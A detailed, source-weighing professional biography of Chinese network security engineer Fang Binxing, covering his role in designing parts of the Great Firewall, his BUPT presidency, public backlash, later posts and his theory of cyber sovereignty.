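# Fang Binxing: A Professional Biography

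## From Harbin to the national network emergency centre, 1978–2007

Fang Binxing (方滨兴) is a Chinese computer scientist and network security engineer, born in the north-eastern city of Harbin on 17 July 1960. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and was president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) from 2007 to 2013. He is best known by the nickname "father of the Great Firewall". He later defended the firewall in public and has since had ties to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells network monitoring and filtering systems.

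The Great Firewall is the combination of laws and network equipment that China uses to block or slow access to selected foreign websites and services. The government does not use the name, according to the South China Morning Post's *The story of China’s Great Firewall, the world’s most sophisticated censorship system*. Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) is the engineering university where Fang studied and first taught. He left in 1999 for CNCERT, the national computer network emergency response centre, which coordinates China's response to attacks on its networks. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) is the country's highest academic body for engineers, and its elected members are called academicians.

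### Studies and teaching in Harbin

Fang reached university through the examinations that Deng Xiaoping restored in 1977. Some 5.7 million candidates competed that year and 273,000 won places, fewer than one in twenty. Fang Yunyu (2011), in *Great Firewall father speaks out*, gave these figures in a career summary beneath her interview with him for the English edition of *Global Times*, a state newspaper. (The two Fangs are not related.)

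That summary is the fullest dated account of his early career. *Global Times* removed the article from its website. A writer recovered the text from Google's cache for Vice's *Father of Great Firewall Speaks Out, Is Promptly Censored*, but without the career summary, which survives in a blogger's copy. Two other sources give good reason to trust that copy. Index on Censorship's *Father of the firewall in controversial interview* (2011), published the same day as the *Global Times* article, mentions his Harbin degrees, his teaching post there and his move to the emergency centre at 39. *Fang Binxing and the Great Firewall*, a profile from the Australian academic project The China Story, includes one of the summary's entries for 2007 and credits it to *Global Times*.

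According to Fang Yunyu, Fang Binxing took his bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate in computer science at HIT between 1978 and 1989, but she gave no separate years. The doctorate is the best supported, since The China Story also places it at HIT in 1989. For the other two, the only further dates come from an automatically generated Google information panel, which lists HIT for 1978–1982, for 1986–1989 and a third time without dates. These dates would fit a bachelor's degree in 1982 and doctoral study from 1986. The master's degree would then fall in between, perhaps by 1984, when he began to teach, but that is a guess. Even the evidence that he took it at HIT comes only from a newspaper summary and the panel, which may draw on the same material.

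The university had barely restarted when he arrived. According to *Harbin Institute of Technology*, the government sent a small number of the university's staff and most of its research equipment south to Chongqing in 1970, and ordered them back in 1973. Undergraduate programmes reopened in 1977 and graduate programmes in 1978, and the first doctoral programmes began in 1982.

Accounts also differ on when he began teaching. Fang Yunyu places him on the HIT staff from 1984 to 1999, while The China Story dates the start of his academic career to after his doctorate. The earlier date is plausible if he taught while working towards the doctorate. By the time he left Harbin, he was a professor of computer science.

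### From viruses to intrusions

The main source on his research in these years is *Academician Fang Binxing*, an admiring profile from City University of Macau. The university dates his work on computer virus defence to 1989 and says he took the lead in the field.

A computer virus is a piece of code that copies itself into other programs, or into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, and runs whenever its host runs. In 1989 viruses usually spread by floppy disk. Defenders had two basic ways to find them. A scanner searches every file for short strings of bytes taken from known viruses. It is fast, but it misses uncatalogued viruses and can miss those that rewrite their own code. An integrity checker records a checksum for each file, a number computed from the file's contents, and raises an alarm when the number changes. It can catch an unknown virus, but it also raises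 a false alarm whenever a user updates a program, and it misses any virus that was already present when it recorded the first checksum. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly sort every possible program into viral and clean.

Fang's monograph *Computer Viruses and Their Prevention* appeared in 1992. City University of Macau calls it an important reference framework for the early development of computer security in China, but gives no citations to support this.

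In the late 1990s his research moved on to network intrusion detection, which involves monitoring traffic to try to spot attacks in progress. One approach compares the traffic with the signatures of known attacks, as a virus scanner does with files. Another builds a statistical model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. This can detect new attacks but also raises many false alarms. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags one per cent of harmless connections, its operators will see about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

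The detector must also search traffic as fast as it arrives, whereas a virus scanner can take an extra minute over a disk. An attacker may split a telltale string across two packets so that neither contains all of it, so the detector has to put the packets back in order before searching them. This work requires skill in protocol analysis, packet reassembly and, above all, fast searching for known strings. An engineer would need the same skills to filter web traffic by keyword.

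### The emergency centre

Fang joined CNCERT in 1999 as deputy chief engineer and became chief engineer and director in 2000, a post he held until 2007. Sources vary more on when the centre was founded. The centre, which calls itself CNCERT/CC, gave the year as 2000 in slides for the International Telecommunication Union. The South China Morning Post dates its official founding to 2001, but also cites reports that it was first assembled in 1999 and a BUPT profile that has Fang starting work there that year. These dates need not conflict, since a government body can hire engineers before it is formally chartered.

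Sources differ on what the centre did. The slides describe a technical hub that gathered and analysed information about security incidents, gave technical support, did research and coordinated the handling of attacks. In 2002 it became a full member of FIRST, the international association of incident response teams. The China Story called it a "shadowy" state body whose engineers came to build important pieces of the Great Firewall. It could have been both, because engineers need to see the traffic on a country's networks to respond to attacks, and access to that traffic is also useful for censorship. The Greater Bay Area Science Forum, a Chinese science conference, lists Fang in *Fang Binxing* (2023) as former director of the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center. It does not mention CNCERT, so this may be the same post under another name.

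He arrived when officials were alarmed about the internet. In 1999 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government would soon outlaw, used it to organise a protest of 10,000 people outside the Communist Party's headquarters in Beijing. The authorities had no warning, according to the South China Morning Post. Fang later told Fang Yunyu that the country had "urgently needed" a filtering system at the time.

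### How the early filter worked

The legal groundwork was three years old by then. A State Council order of 1996 required every direct connection between China and the foreign internet to pass through international ports that the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications ran. This gave the state a small number of places at which to watch all the traffic. China has never published the design of what it installed there, so the account below rests on what outside researchers worked out by sending test traffic across the border and observing what came back. For keyword filtering the sequence was roughly this:

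1. A user in China opens a connection to a foreign web server. The two computers exchange a short greeting under TCP, the protocol that numbers the pieces of a message so that the receiver can put them in order.
2. The user's browser sends its request, which includes the address of the page. In the early 2000s most web traffic had no encryption, so any machine on the route could read the request and the page that came back.
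3. Equipment at the border copies the packets to an inspection machine that stands beside the main line. The originals travel on, so the inspection does not hold up ordinary traffic.
4. The inspection machine groups the packets by connection and searches them for any string on its list of forbidden words and addresses.
5. If it finds one, it forges a TCP "reset" packet, the signal by which one computer tells another that the connection is over. It sends a reset to each side under the other's address. Both computers believe that the other has hung up, and the user sees an error message.
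6. For a while afterwards the system also cuts new connections between the same two computers, even when they contain nothing forbidden.

The inspection machine can break off an exchange without blocking any packets, as long as its forged reset arrives before the exchange finishes. The method therefore needs few resources and is hard to tell from an ordinary network fault, but two computers that agree to ignore the resets can keep communicating. Encryption is a bigger obstacle because it hides the words the filter looks for. According to the South China Morning Post, keyword filtering became harder as encrypted web traffic spread. The system also had cruder tools. Border routers could discard all traffic to a listed numerical address, and the system could return a false address when a computer looked up a banned site.

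A filter of this kind depends on how fast it can search. Around 2000, a backbone link commonly carried 2.5 gigabits a second, or about 312 million bytes, which left 3.2 nanoseconds for each byte. A simple program would test every keyword at every position in the text, which can take up to *n* × *k* × *m* comparisons for *n* bytes of text and *k* keywords of length *m*. With a thousand keywords, testing the first letters alone would take more than 300 billion comparisons a second, which no computer of the time could do.

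The standard solution dates from 1975, when Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick of Bell Labs showed how to merge all the keywords into a single branching structure. The program reads each byte of text once and moves from one point in the structure to the next. When a partial match fails, a stored link sends the program to the longest other partial match that is still possible, so it never rereads the text. The search time grows with the length of the text and hardly at all with the number of keywords, but the structure can take a lot of memory. A thousand keywords of ten bytes each can produce 10,000 points, and a full table with an entry at each point for each of the 256 possible next bytes would have 2.56 million entries, too many for the fast memory inside an ordinary processor of that period. Chinese text makes the keyword list longer, because the same word has different bytes in the mainland,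 Taiwanese and international encodings. Much of the research on fast matching is about ways to shrink the table or skip parts of the text.

City University of Macau lists "high-efficiency text matching algorithms" among Fang's research fields. This expertise is closely relevant to the filter, but it is just as relevant to virus scanners and intrusion detectors, and there is no public record of which algorithm the border machines ran or who wrote it.

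Fang conceded in the 2011 interview that the firewall often blocked a whole site because it contained sensitive words, and compared this to airport guards confiscating water because their equipment cannot tell it from nitroglycerin. A string search cannot distinguish a page that denounces a banned movement from one that promotes it, because both contain the movement's name.

### How far the nickname is true

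Chinese internet users write the nickname as GFW之父, "father of the GFW". Fang Binxing's own claim was narrower: he confirmed to Fang Yunyu that he had been head designer for key parts of the firewall. He said his design won because it was "the most excellent", which implies that there were rival designs, though he named none. When she asked how the system worked, he said it was confidential.

Newspapers have given him more credit. The Independent's *Postcard from... Beijing* says he "invented" the firewall. The opening sentence of the Los Angeles Times' *Father of China’s ‘Great Firewall’ is unrepentant* (2011) calls the firewall both "his invention" and technology "he helped create". A wire report, *Father of Great Firewall forced to remove microblog* (2010), more cautiously describes him as "widely seen as the architect". China Digital Times' *Father of the Great Firewall*, an entry in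 an online guide to Chinese internet slang, calls him the "main architect" and, a line later, says he "played a key role". None of these writers offers evidence of his part in the design beyond the interview. The South China Morning Post says that the firewall as it exists today is not the work of any one person.

Fang Yunyu wrote that the firewall "reportedly" launched in 1998 and came online about 2003. The Los Angeles Times took this to mean that the technology was already operational in 1998, and the South China Morning Post took it to mean that Fang became head designer that year. The interview supports neither reading. Fang was still teaching in Harbin in 1998, and The China Story dates his work on the firewall from his appointment to the emergency centre in 1999. He may have advised from Harbin, but no source reports this. Some blocking also predates 2003. Google's Chinese search engine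 was slow and sometimes unreachable from its launch in 2000, and the authorities blocked Google completely for nine days in 2002. Most likely, the government began the project in 1998, Fang joined it in 1999 and took charge of major components, and these entered full service around 2003, adding to the blocking that already existed.

Chinese institutions describe the same years in different terms. According to City University of Macau, in 1999 Fang "pioneered the concept of constructing national information security infrastructure" and led the development of its core systems. The year matches his move to CNCERT, and "core systems" resembles "key parts", so it is reasonable to suspect that the university and the newspapers mean the same project. But this is not certain, because a national security infrastructure could also include attack monitoring, emergency response and disaster recovery,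 all of which the university lists among his research fields. The university's account does not use the word "firewall", but this proves little either way, because the term has no official standing in China.

In 2001 Fang received a special allowance from the State Council, China's cabinet. According to The China Story, this was "presumably for his work on Internet censorship", but the 2011 career summary lists the allowance without a reason. Also in 2001, he received an "advanced individual" award from the ministries of public security, civil affairs and human resources, together with the Communist Party's publicity department, organisation department and commission for political and legal affairs. The involvement of police and propaganda officials, who do not usually give prizes for computer science, more strongly suggests a link to censorship, but the summary gives no reason for this award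 either.

It is therefore fair to call Fang the "head designer of important parts" of the system, but not its "inventor". The first description rests on his own confirmation and on his post at the centre that reportedly built the system. Nobody outside the project has been able to establish how large his parts were, or what he designed himself rather than directed.

### Academician

The CAE elected Fang in 2005, according to Fang Yunyu. Li Han, of Tsinghua University's news centre, reported that the academy holds elections every two years and chose 50 new members in 2005, and that membership is the highest academic rank in engineering in China. In 2006 Fang received an award for innovation in the information industry. The career summary attributes it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but that ministry did not exist until 2008, so the award presumably came from its predecessor,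 the Ministry of Information Industry.

Official biographies from the Greater Bay Area Science Forum and the University of Macau (*Speaker Profile*) credit Fang with six first or second prizes of the National Science and Technology Progress Award, the main state prize for applied research, and more than ten provincial or ministerial awards. Neither lists the projects or years, or separates the first prizes from the second. The total covers his whole career, so it doesn't show how many of the prizes date from his time at CNCERT or whether any were for filtering technology.

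His publications are somewhat easier to check. City University of Macau counted more than 400 papers and three monographs as of March 2017. The other two institutions credit him with five books, perhaps because they include later titles or define a book more loosely. The *Binxing Fang* page on dblp, an international index of computer science publications, listed at least 119 journal articles by 2026. That figure excludes conference papers, and dblp has limited coverage of Chinese-language journals, so it is consistent with the count of more than 400. Several of the newest articles are about detecting malicious traffic and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Fang took up this subject in Harbin in the late 1990s. He is one of five to seven authors on these articles, and a count of 400 papers for a senior Chinese academician reflects the work of his research groups as much as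 his own.

Fang left the emergency centre in 2007. That year he became a special adviser on information security to the Ministry of Public Security and a distinguished professor at the National University of Defense Technology, and in December he took over as president of BUPT.

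## President of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, 2007–2013

BUPT trains engineers for China's telephone and data networks. It was founded in 1955 as the Beijing Institute of Posts and Telecommunications, according to Sun's *Globalization Progress at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications*. Most of its courses are in applied science and engineering, but it also teaches management, the humanities and the natural sciences, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *Introduction to Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications*. That profile also lists it among 73 key national universities under the Ministry of Education.

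The ministry appoints the presidents of the universities it runs directly. Its reasons for choosing Fang are not public, though a telecommunications university could clearly use an academician who had just spent seven years running the national emergency centre. Only Fang Yunyu gives the month of his appointment, and she calls the post "dean", probably a loose translation of the Chinese title. *People & Points No. 28, 2013* (2013), in the official weekly Beijing Review, confirms the year and calls him president.

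### Running the university

Journalists who wrote about Fang in these years took little interest in how he ran BUPT, and little is known about his record on teaching and research centres there. By his first year, the Ministry of Education had put BUPT at the head of seven Chinese universities helping to set up a new engineering university in Islamabad, a large project paid for entirely by the Pakistani government. BUPT's recruitment notice, *北京邮电大学与巴基斯坦—中国工程技术大学联合教师招聘启事*, advertised twelve long-term teaching posts there, four of them for heads of subject programmes, with work due to start in September 2008. The notice does not mention Fang, and the ministry may have formed the group before he arrived.

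His work as a government adviser is better documented. Chen reports in *Great Fire Wall architect Fang Binxing quits as president of Beijing university* that the university's website listed him as a technical adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee and to several ministries, including those for public security and defence. He criticised Google and the network equipment maker Cisco for their ties to the US government. He also urged Beijing to set up a committee to screen foreign software and hardware for back doors, which are ways into a system hidden from its owner. Chen pointed out that Fang gave this advice long before June 2013, when the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden disclosed American attacks on China's main networks. The disclosure supported Fang's general worry about American spying, but it did not show that the networks' suppliers had built in back doors.

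### The charge against Google

In March 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search service and began sending users to its site in Hong Kong. That month Fang appeared on China Central Television, the state broadcaster, and accused Google of practising censorship itself. He cited Chilling Effects, an American archive of legal demands to remove online material. When Google dropped a search result because of such a demand, it often sent the archive a copy of the demand and linked to that copy at the bottom of the results page.

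The charge was accurate in that Google did remove search results, and from 2006 it had even censored its Chinese search engine to satisfy the Chinese authorities. But readers can still reach a page that Google drops from its results by using another search engine or typing in the address, whereas the firewall blocks access to the page itself. Readers could also use the archive to find out who had demanded a removal, while a connection broken by the firewall looks like a network fault.

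### Driven off Weibo

Fang's new position made him a public figure, and The China Story dates the online abuse against him from his time at the university. The first big wave came in December 2010, when he opened an account on Weibo, Sina's microblog service. Sina had invited him, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Father' of firewall's microblog removed after user backlash*. He posted three times one morning, and hostile comments began arriving within minutes. One user wrote that the firewall had taken away people's freedom to use the internet, and that the people would now take away his right to a microblog.

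Estimates of the response range from hundreds of comments to Fang Yunyu's later figure of nearly 10,000 users leaving messages within three hours. Sina's editors were deleting comments as they came in, which may explain part of the gap. Observers also disagreed about whether the anger was spontaneous. Some users thought it was a campaign by activists, and the South China Morning Post found a call to "besiege" the account that had more than 4,000 followers by mid-afternoon. The anger could have been both spontaneous and organised, since an organised appeal can spread only if many people already share the grievance.

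The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 December that hostile comments from users had driven Fang off his own microblog. His posts disappeared that day, a Monday, according to *Father of Great Firewall forced to remove microblog*. Sina's spokesman, Liu Qi, said Fang had asked the company to remove the posts and the comments. Sina also blocked Weibo searches for his name because the comments were "too negative", one of its editors said. Chinese internet companies like Sina have to police what users write on their own sites, which is a different form of censorship from the one that had made Fang famous.

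Fang kept quiet about the episode for two months. He then told Fang Yunyu that he regarded the abuse as "a sacrifice for my country", and compared his critics to people who fail to get an American visa and take it out on the visa official. The comparison is partly fair, because the government decided to filter the internet. But unlike a visa official, who only carries out policy, Fang had designed the firewall and was proud of his design.

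### His case for filtering

The interview appeared on 18 February 2011, just after protesters who had organised partly through social media brought down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. On 15 February, Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, had announced that her government would spend $25 million that year to help people get around controls such as China's. *Global Times* ran the interview in its English edition, which had a small and largely foreign readership, but not in its Chinese edition, which according to the Los Angeles Times was far more nationalistic in tone. Sina's English-language site also carried it. On the evening it was published, Fang Yunyu told Index on Censorship that she was afraid of the impact the piece was having.

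In the text that Vice preserved, Fang called firewalls a "common phenomenon around the world" and said that, as far as he knew, about 180 countries monitored the internet, including South Korea and the United States. He also presented filtering as national defence, saying that some countries wanted North Korea to open up its internet, but that "other countries would get the upper hand" if it did. Finally, he likened the firewall to traffic control, saying that drivers obey the rules and citizens should "just play with what they have".

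In the same article, Zhang Zhi'an, a journalism professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the firewall "a natural reaction to something newborn and unknown". This defence is better known than Fang's own and is sometimes credited to him. Zhang was explaining why the government began to pay serious attention to the internet in 1998, when mainland China reached one million users. He added that China should listen to foreign opinion about its internet but keep to its own timetable.

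Fang had six virtual private networks (VPNs) on his home computer. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another computer, often abroad, so the equipment at the border cannot see which sites the user visits. He said he used them only to test whether the firewall or the VPN would win, and had no interest in reading "messy information like some of that anti-government stuff". He acknowledged that the firewall was losing at the time and needed improvement.

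### How far the comparison holds

Other countries do restrict the internet. Fang Yunyu cited Germany, which blocks neo-Nazi material. South Korea blocks North Korean websites, and the Snowden documents later showed how widely the United States monitored online communications. If Fang Binxing meant only that governments of every kind monitor the internet and some democracies block parts of it, he was right.

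His figure of 180 is harder to assess. He gave no source, and the United Nations had only 192 members at the time, so the figure would include nearly every state in the world. The word "monitor" also covers very different activities, such as police tapping a suspect's email under a court order or an emergency centre counting infected computers. Neither stops the public from reading foreign news. Fang was defending a system that blocks content, and we can infer little about how many countries do that from the number that monitor the internet.

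The other weak point was scale. As his interviewer noticed, Fang avoided discussing what other countries censored, or how much, compared with China. Germany restricts a type of material that its published laws forbid, whereas China was blocking Facebook, YouTube and Twitter entirely. Fang Yunyu wrote that many Chinese internet users were annoyed at losing "such apparently harmless fare". In 2017 Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, ranked China as the world's worst abuser of internet freedom for the third year running. That ranking covers a stricter period than 2011, and it takes account of prison sentences and rules on VPNs as well as Fang's filter.

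The traffic comparison has a similar problem. Traffic rules are public, and a driver who is fined can find out which rule he broke and contest the fine. The firewall's workings are secret and it often blocked too much, as Fang admitted, so a user who obeyed every rule could lose access to a harmless page without learning why.

Hong Bo, a technology blogger in Beijing, answered the national defence argument by telling the Los Angeles Times that blocking open-source sites, such as the one for Google's Android software, did far more damage to China's development than censoring anti-government material. Fang's argument assumes that foreign information weakens a country. That may be true of hostile propaganda, but preventing programmers from downloading free software also weakens the country. Fang did not address this harm in the interview.

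### The shoe at Wuhan University

On 19 May 2011 Fang gave a talk at Wuhan University's School of Computer Science. A young man who called himself "hanunyi" on Twitter wrote that he had thrown an egg and two shoes at Fang. He said that the egg missed, the first shoe hit Fang, and a man and a woman blocked the second (Olesen, 2011, *Designer of Chinese web controls hit by shoe*, Associated Press). The BBC and The New York Times covered the incident the same day.

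Fang's office denied that any attack took place, as Boing Boing (2011) noted. But a local police officer told the Associated Press that police had gone to the university to investigate a shoe-throwing incident targeting Fang. The man posted photographs of the lecture hall door, a hand holding an egg and his bare feet after he ran away, but none shows the throw. The officer's statement makes it very likely that somebody threw something, but the claim that a shoe hit Fang rests on the thrower's word.

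Stories about the event soon grew more elaborate. According to the China Media Project (2011), some online versions described several students attacking together while security staff held back scores of others trying to force their way into the building. Some reports called the thrower a Wuhan University student, but he said he did not attend that university. Other accounts place him at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, also in Wuhan.

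He gave CNN a practical reason, saying that Fang's work forced him to spend money to reach websites that should be free and made the internet very inconvenient to use. The student was presumably referring to the cost of VPNs. Fang used six of them himself, but to test the firewall.

The Taipei Times (2011) reported that many Chinese internet users praised the thrower and that the authorities later deleted posts about him. Fang then avoided public attention for two years, according to The China Story.

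### The Chongqing report

In April 2012, during a political scandal involving Bo Xilai, The New York Times reported that Fang had helped to create a large surveillance system for Bo in Chongqing, the municipality in south-west China where Bo had been Communist Party secretary. The system included wiretaps and internet monitoring. Bo had been a contender for the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, until the leadership removed him from the Chongqing post that March.

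According to the newspaper's account, quoted in The Diplomat's *Bo Xilai and Wiretapping* (2012), the system grew out of a state-funded build-up several years earlier that was officially meant to fight crime and keep the city politically stable. The newspaper's sources named Bo's police chief, Wang Lijun, as its architect. They said that in August 2011 the operation intercepted a telephone call to President Hu Jintao from Ma Wen, a senior anti-corruption official visiting the city. Anti-bugging equipment detected the interception, and investigators from Beijing followed.

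The report relied on anonymous editors, academics, party members and others with ties to the military. Nearly a dozen officials with party connections confirmed that the wiretapping operation existed, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. They spoke after Bo's fall, when the leadership had good reason to want him discredited. Still, later evidence supports part of the story. During Wang's trial in September 2012, state media reported that he had regularly carried out unauthorised surveillance, according to Radio Free Asia's *Top Cop 'Covered Up' Murder* (2012).

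This supports the claim that the police spied on people illegally, but it does not establish what Fang did. The Diplomat, The National and PBS NewsHour all summarised the New York Times report without mentioning him. He could plausibly have helped, because he had advised the Ministry of Public Security since 2007 and a city police force could easily have sought his expertise. But he could have worked on a system for catching criminals without knowing that Bo would use it to spy on the country's leaders. Fang does not appear to have responded publicly to the report. He remained president of BUPT for more than a year afterwards, which suggests that the authorities did not blame him for the scandal.

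### Resignation

On 27 June 2013 Fang told students at BUPT's graduation ceremony that he was stepping down. He said he had suffered a serious illness and could no longer work late into the night. Chen, citing the university's website, quoted him as saying he could "no longer put both academic research and administrative duty on my shoulders". Beijing Review also attributed his departure to exhaustion from the double workload.

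In his speech, Fang told the students that the term of the university's whole administrative leadership was ending and that he had informed the authorities he would not serve another. He was therefore declining a new term, although most reports used the word "resign" and Global Voices' *Father of China's Great Firewall to Quit His Job as University President* (2013) called the decision abrupt.

Internet users responded to the news with thousands of angry comments, and some wished him a quick death. Global Voices translated one that said goodbye to the "father of 404 Not Found", a reference to the error message for a missing web page. One user joked about the timing, because Snowden had just been in the news, but nobody produced evidence that Fang was leaving for any reason other than the one he gave. As The China Story observed, the people cursing him were not former students complaining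 about how he had run the university. His office and the university's public relations department confirmed to Chen that he was leaving, but would not give a date, name a successor or say where he was going next.

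## Guangzhou, Shenzhen and the export of filtering technology, 2013–2026

After BUPT, Fang held posts at a state-owned electronics company, laboratories and universities while also heading professional societies. Profiles of him seldom give starting dates, so the second column below shows the earliest date a source places him in each post, which may be later than his appointment.

| Post | First recorded | Last recorded |
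|---|---|---|
| Chair, Cyber Security Association of China | 25 March 2016, when the association began | Has since left, on an unknown date |
| Senior chief scientist, China Electronics Corporation (CEC) | 2018, as his affiliation | December 2024 |
| Chief scientist, Geedge Networks | 2018 | September 2025 |
| HIT: helped to found its School of Cyber Science and Technology; adjunct professor | June 2019 | December 2024 |
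| Head of the department of new networks, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | May 2023 | December 2024 |
| President, Chinese Information Processing Society | May 2023 | December 2024 |
| Professor and honorary dean, Cyberspace Institute of Advanced Technology, Guangzhou University | December 2024 | November 2026, as professor |

Fang still appeared in public as a Guangzhou University professor in November 2026. The latest evidence for his posts at CEC, Peng Cheng Laboratory, the information processing society and HIT is *Seminar Hall in Fang’s Experimental Graduate Program* (2024), HKUST (Guangzhou)'s announcement of a lecture he gave there that December. He probably still holds most of these posts, since no source reports that he has left, but honorary and advisory posts often lapse without notice.

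Fang's post at the Cyber Security Association was the most political of his new roles. *What to Make of the Newly Established CyberSecurity Association of China*, a 2016 commentary from the American think tank CSIS, describes the association as an industry group under Communist Party control. Its 257 founding members included senior people from Alibaba and BUPT, but nobody from outside China. Fang told interviewers that it would work on new laws, support for domestic technology, the security of products and systems, and the interests of Chinese companies abroad. He also listed "public opinion supervision", which CSIS took to mean help with information control and propaganda.

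In the same interviews, he defended buying from Chinese companies even when foreign rivals might have better technology, because Chinese companies must obey Chinese law. This continued his earlier campaign against foreign equipment that might have back doors. But a foreign government could use the same reasoning to avoid Chinese suppliers, and Fang was soon connected with a Chinese supplier that sold to foreign governments.

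In April 2016, while Fang was giving a lecture at HIT, the firewall blocked the South Korean websites he wanted to show. He tried to reach them through a VPN in front of the audience, with mixed success. The expected question session did not take place, and internet users mocked him.

### The cyber range

The University of Macau lists cyber ranges among Fang's main research subjects, along with social networks and the security of new technology such as cloud computing. A cyber range is a closed copy of a real network where people can practise attack and defence without harming anyone. *Downrange*, a survey for a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 19 of China's 34 provinces had cyber ranges finished or under construction by 2022 (Cary, 2022).

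Most ranges consist of virtual machines, which are programs that imitate whole computers. The builder decides how the machines connect, which operating systems they run and what defences they have. Some ranges add real industrial hardware, because a program may not behave exactly like the controller in a power station. The most ambitious reproduce the network of a particular city, including its traffic systems and cameras.

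One team then attacks and another defends. The teams may be students, staff of security companies or the engineers who run a utility, and at some Chinese ranges they include soldiers. The operator can test whether a security product detects a new kind of malware, or find which route into the network is least likely to alert the defenders. Suppose a power company is choosing between two intrusion detectors. The operator copies the company's network, has the same team attack it with each detector in turn, and records when the team gets in, when the alarm sounds and how many alarms are false. The operator resets the virtual machines between trials, so both trials start from the same state. The results are less reliable if the copy is inaccurate, and Cary notes that few ranges truly simulate a real network.

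Peng Cheng Laboratory, which opened in 2019 with money from the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments, has cyber ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, general security development and artificial intelligence. It also runs the Pengcheng Cup, a competition on linked ranges at different sites. The fifth competition drew more than 500 teams and nearly 1,600 people from over 300 universities, companies and research institutes, according to Venustech, a security company that built the financial part. The organisers supplied more than twenty scenarios based on infrastructure such as energy, transport and telecommunications.

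The same exercise trains attackers and defenders, so it is hard to tell how much of this work is defensive. Cary thinks the Chinese military may use Peng Cheng Laboratory to practise attacks. Cary bases this on the laboratory's computing power, on partners such as the National University of Defense Technology, and on the involvement of a professor who runs a military-affiliated laboratory, not on the record of any particular exercise. The survey also reports that in 2019 Guangzhou University and a military university received government money to develop a way to measure how well malware works on a range. It does not mention Fang in connection with either.

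When HKUST (Guangzhou) announced Fang's 2024 lecture, it credited him with a "defensive framework" that secured the Winter Olympics, the Asian Games and the Canton Fair, a large trade fair in Guangzhou. The announcement does not describe the framework or any attacks it stopped.

### The graduate class

Fang's other project is a training scheme for graduate students, 方滨兴研究生班, or the "Fang class" for short. It is based on a seminar in which students teach each other from recent research papers. He lectured on the method in Guangzhou in December 2024 and in Hainan two days later.

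Before the seminar, a student chooses a new piece of research, studies it with help from teachers and prepares a talk. At the seminar, the student presents the work, classmates and teachers ask questions, and invited experts assess the talk and the answers. Afterwards, the student writes a summary, the teachers review it, and participants can revisit the session online. Hainan University's *HNU Holds 34th Distinguished Scientist Lecture* (2025) reports that Fang drew on the Feynman technique, a study method named after the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a person explains a subject in simple terms to find gaps in their understanding.

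Fang gives the course three aims. "Source tracing" means learning a result and the principles behind it. "Entropy reduction", a term borrowed from physics, means finding the central difficulty in a complicated problem. The third is critical thinking, which he describes as understanding a problem quickly by questioning it.

The class has spread beyond Guangzhou. City University of Macau's *The Opening Ceremony and On-site Class of Fang Class Seminar Hall* (2025) describes a session on 13 April 2025, the scheme's first in-person session at a university outside mainland China. Students presented papers in six rooms at once, on subjects including AI security, data privacy and blockchain, while Fang went from room to room. The reviewers included two other academicians, which is unusual for a graduate seminar. The universities praise the results but publish no comparison with students taught in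 other ways.

### The argument for cyber sovereignty

In 2011 Fang defended the firewall with loose comparisons to traffic rules and visa officials, but by 2016 he had a formal theory. *Research on Cyberspace Sovereignty* (Fang, Zou and Zhu, 2016) defines cyber sovereignty as the natural extension of a state's sovereignty to the computer and communication systems on its territory, the data they carry and what people do with them.

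The theory matches the parts of a state to the parts of a network. Equipment corresponds to territory, online identities to population, data to resources, and the rules on handling data to the system of government. The border is the set of device ports that connect a country's equipment directly to equipment abroad. This definition closely matches the international ports through which China had routed its foreign traffic since 1996, and where it had installed the firewall.

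Fang and colleagues then give each state four rights:

- **Independence:** no other country may constrain or interfere with its network.
- **Equality:** every state has the same say in running the international internet, under a rule of "one state, one vote".
- **Self-defence:** it may guard its network frontier and build military forces for the purpose.
- **Jurisdiction:** it may govern the equipment, data and activity within its borders.

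Their proposal on root name servers falls under independence. When a user enters an address ending in .cn, the network must find the computers that hold the records for .cn. That information comes ultimately from the root, a list of all top-level domains such as .cn and .com. Fang and colleagues object that the world depends on only 13 root name servers and that most countries host none of them. In principle, whoever controls the list could remove a country's domain from it.

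The proposal would let an alliance of states run the root of the domain name system together. The operator of each top-level domain would report its details to the original root, as it does now, and also to root servers in other countries. If the original root dropped .cn, the other servers would still have its details. The design is modelled on the way large networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, without a central directory.

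The figure of 13 root servers exaggerates the danger, because each is a group of machines with copies in many countries, including China. But all the copies carry the same list, so the worry about who edits it is reasonable. The harder problem is that if two governments name different operators for the same domain, a user's destination could depend on which country's root answered. The routing system on which the scheme is modeled already has this weakness. In 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route, which spread and cut off YouTube in much of the world for about two hours. The 2016 paper gives the root scheme only a few sentences and does not explain how states would settle such a conflict.

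The paper is stronger in its reply to the claim that the internet has no territory or borders. It notes that a government could shut down the parts of Microsoft's cloud on its soil, and that South Korea blocks a North Korean website hosted in Shenyang, China. It also cites an American court that ordered a Shanghai company to give up the domain cnnews.com because it infringed CNN's trademark. These cases show that states exercise power over the internet, including states that dislike the term "cyber sovereignty".

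Fang's *Cyberspace Sovereignty* (2018) develops the theory at book length, using the same four elements and adding more examples of internet regulation in the United States, Europe and Asia. Its subtitle refers to a "community of common future in cyberspace". The publisher also recommended the book to government departments as a reference for making decisions.

The main objection to the doctrine is that it lets a government restrict speech and the flow of information and call this an internal affair. Hao, writing in PRISM, a journal of the US National Defense University, notes that such criticism mostly targets China's firewalls. Fang and colleagues answer with the example of the Schengen Area, where European countries have largely abolished checks at their shared borders but remain sovereign. They argue that sovereignty therefore need not prevent free movement, and that any limits come from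 each government's policy.

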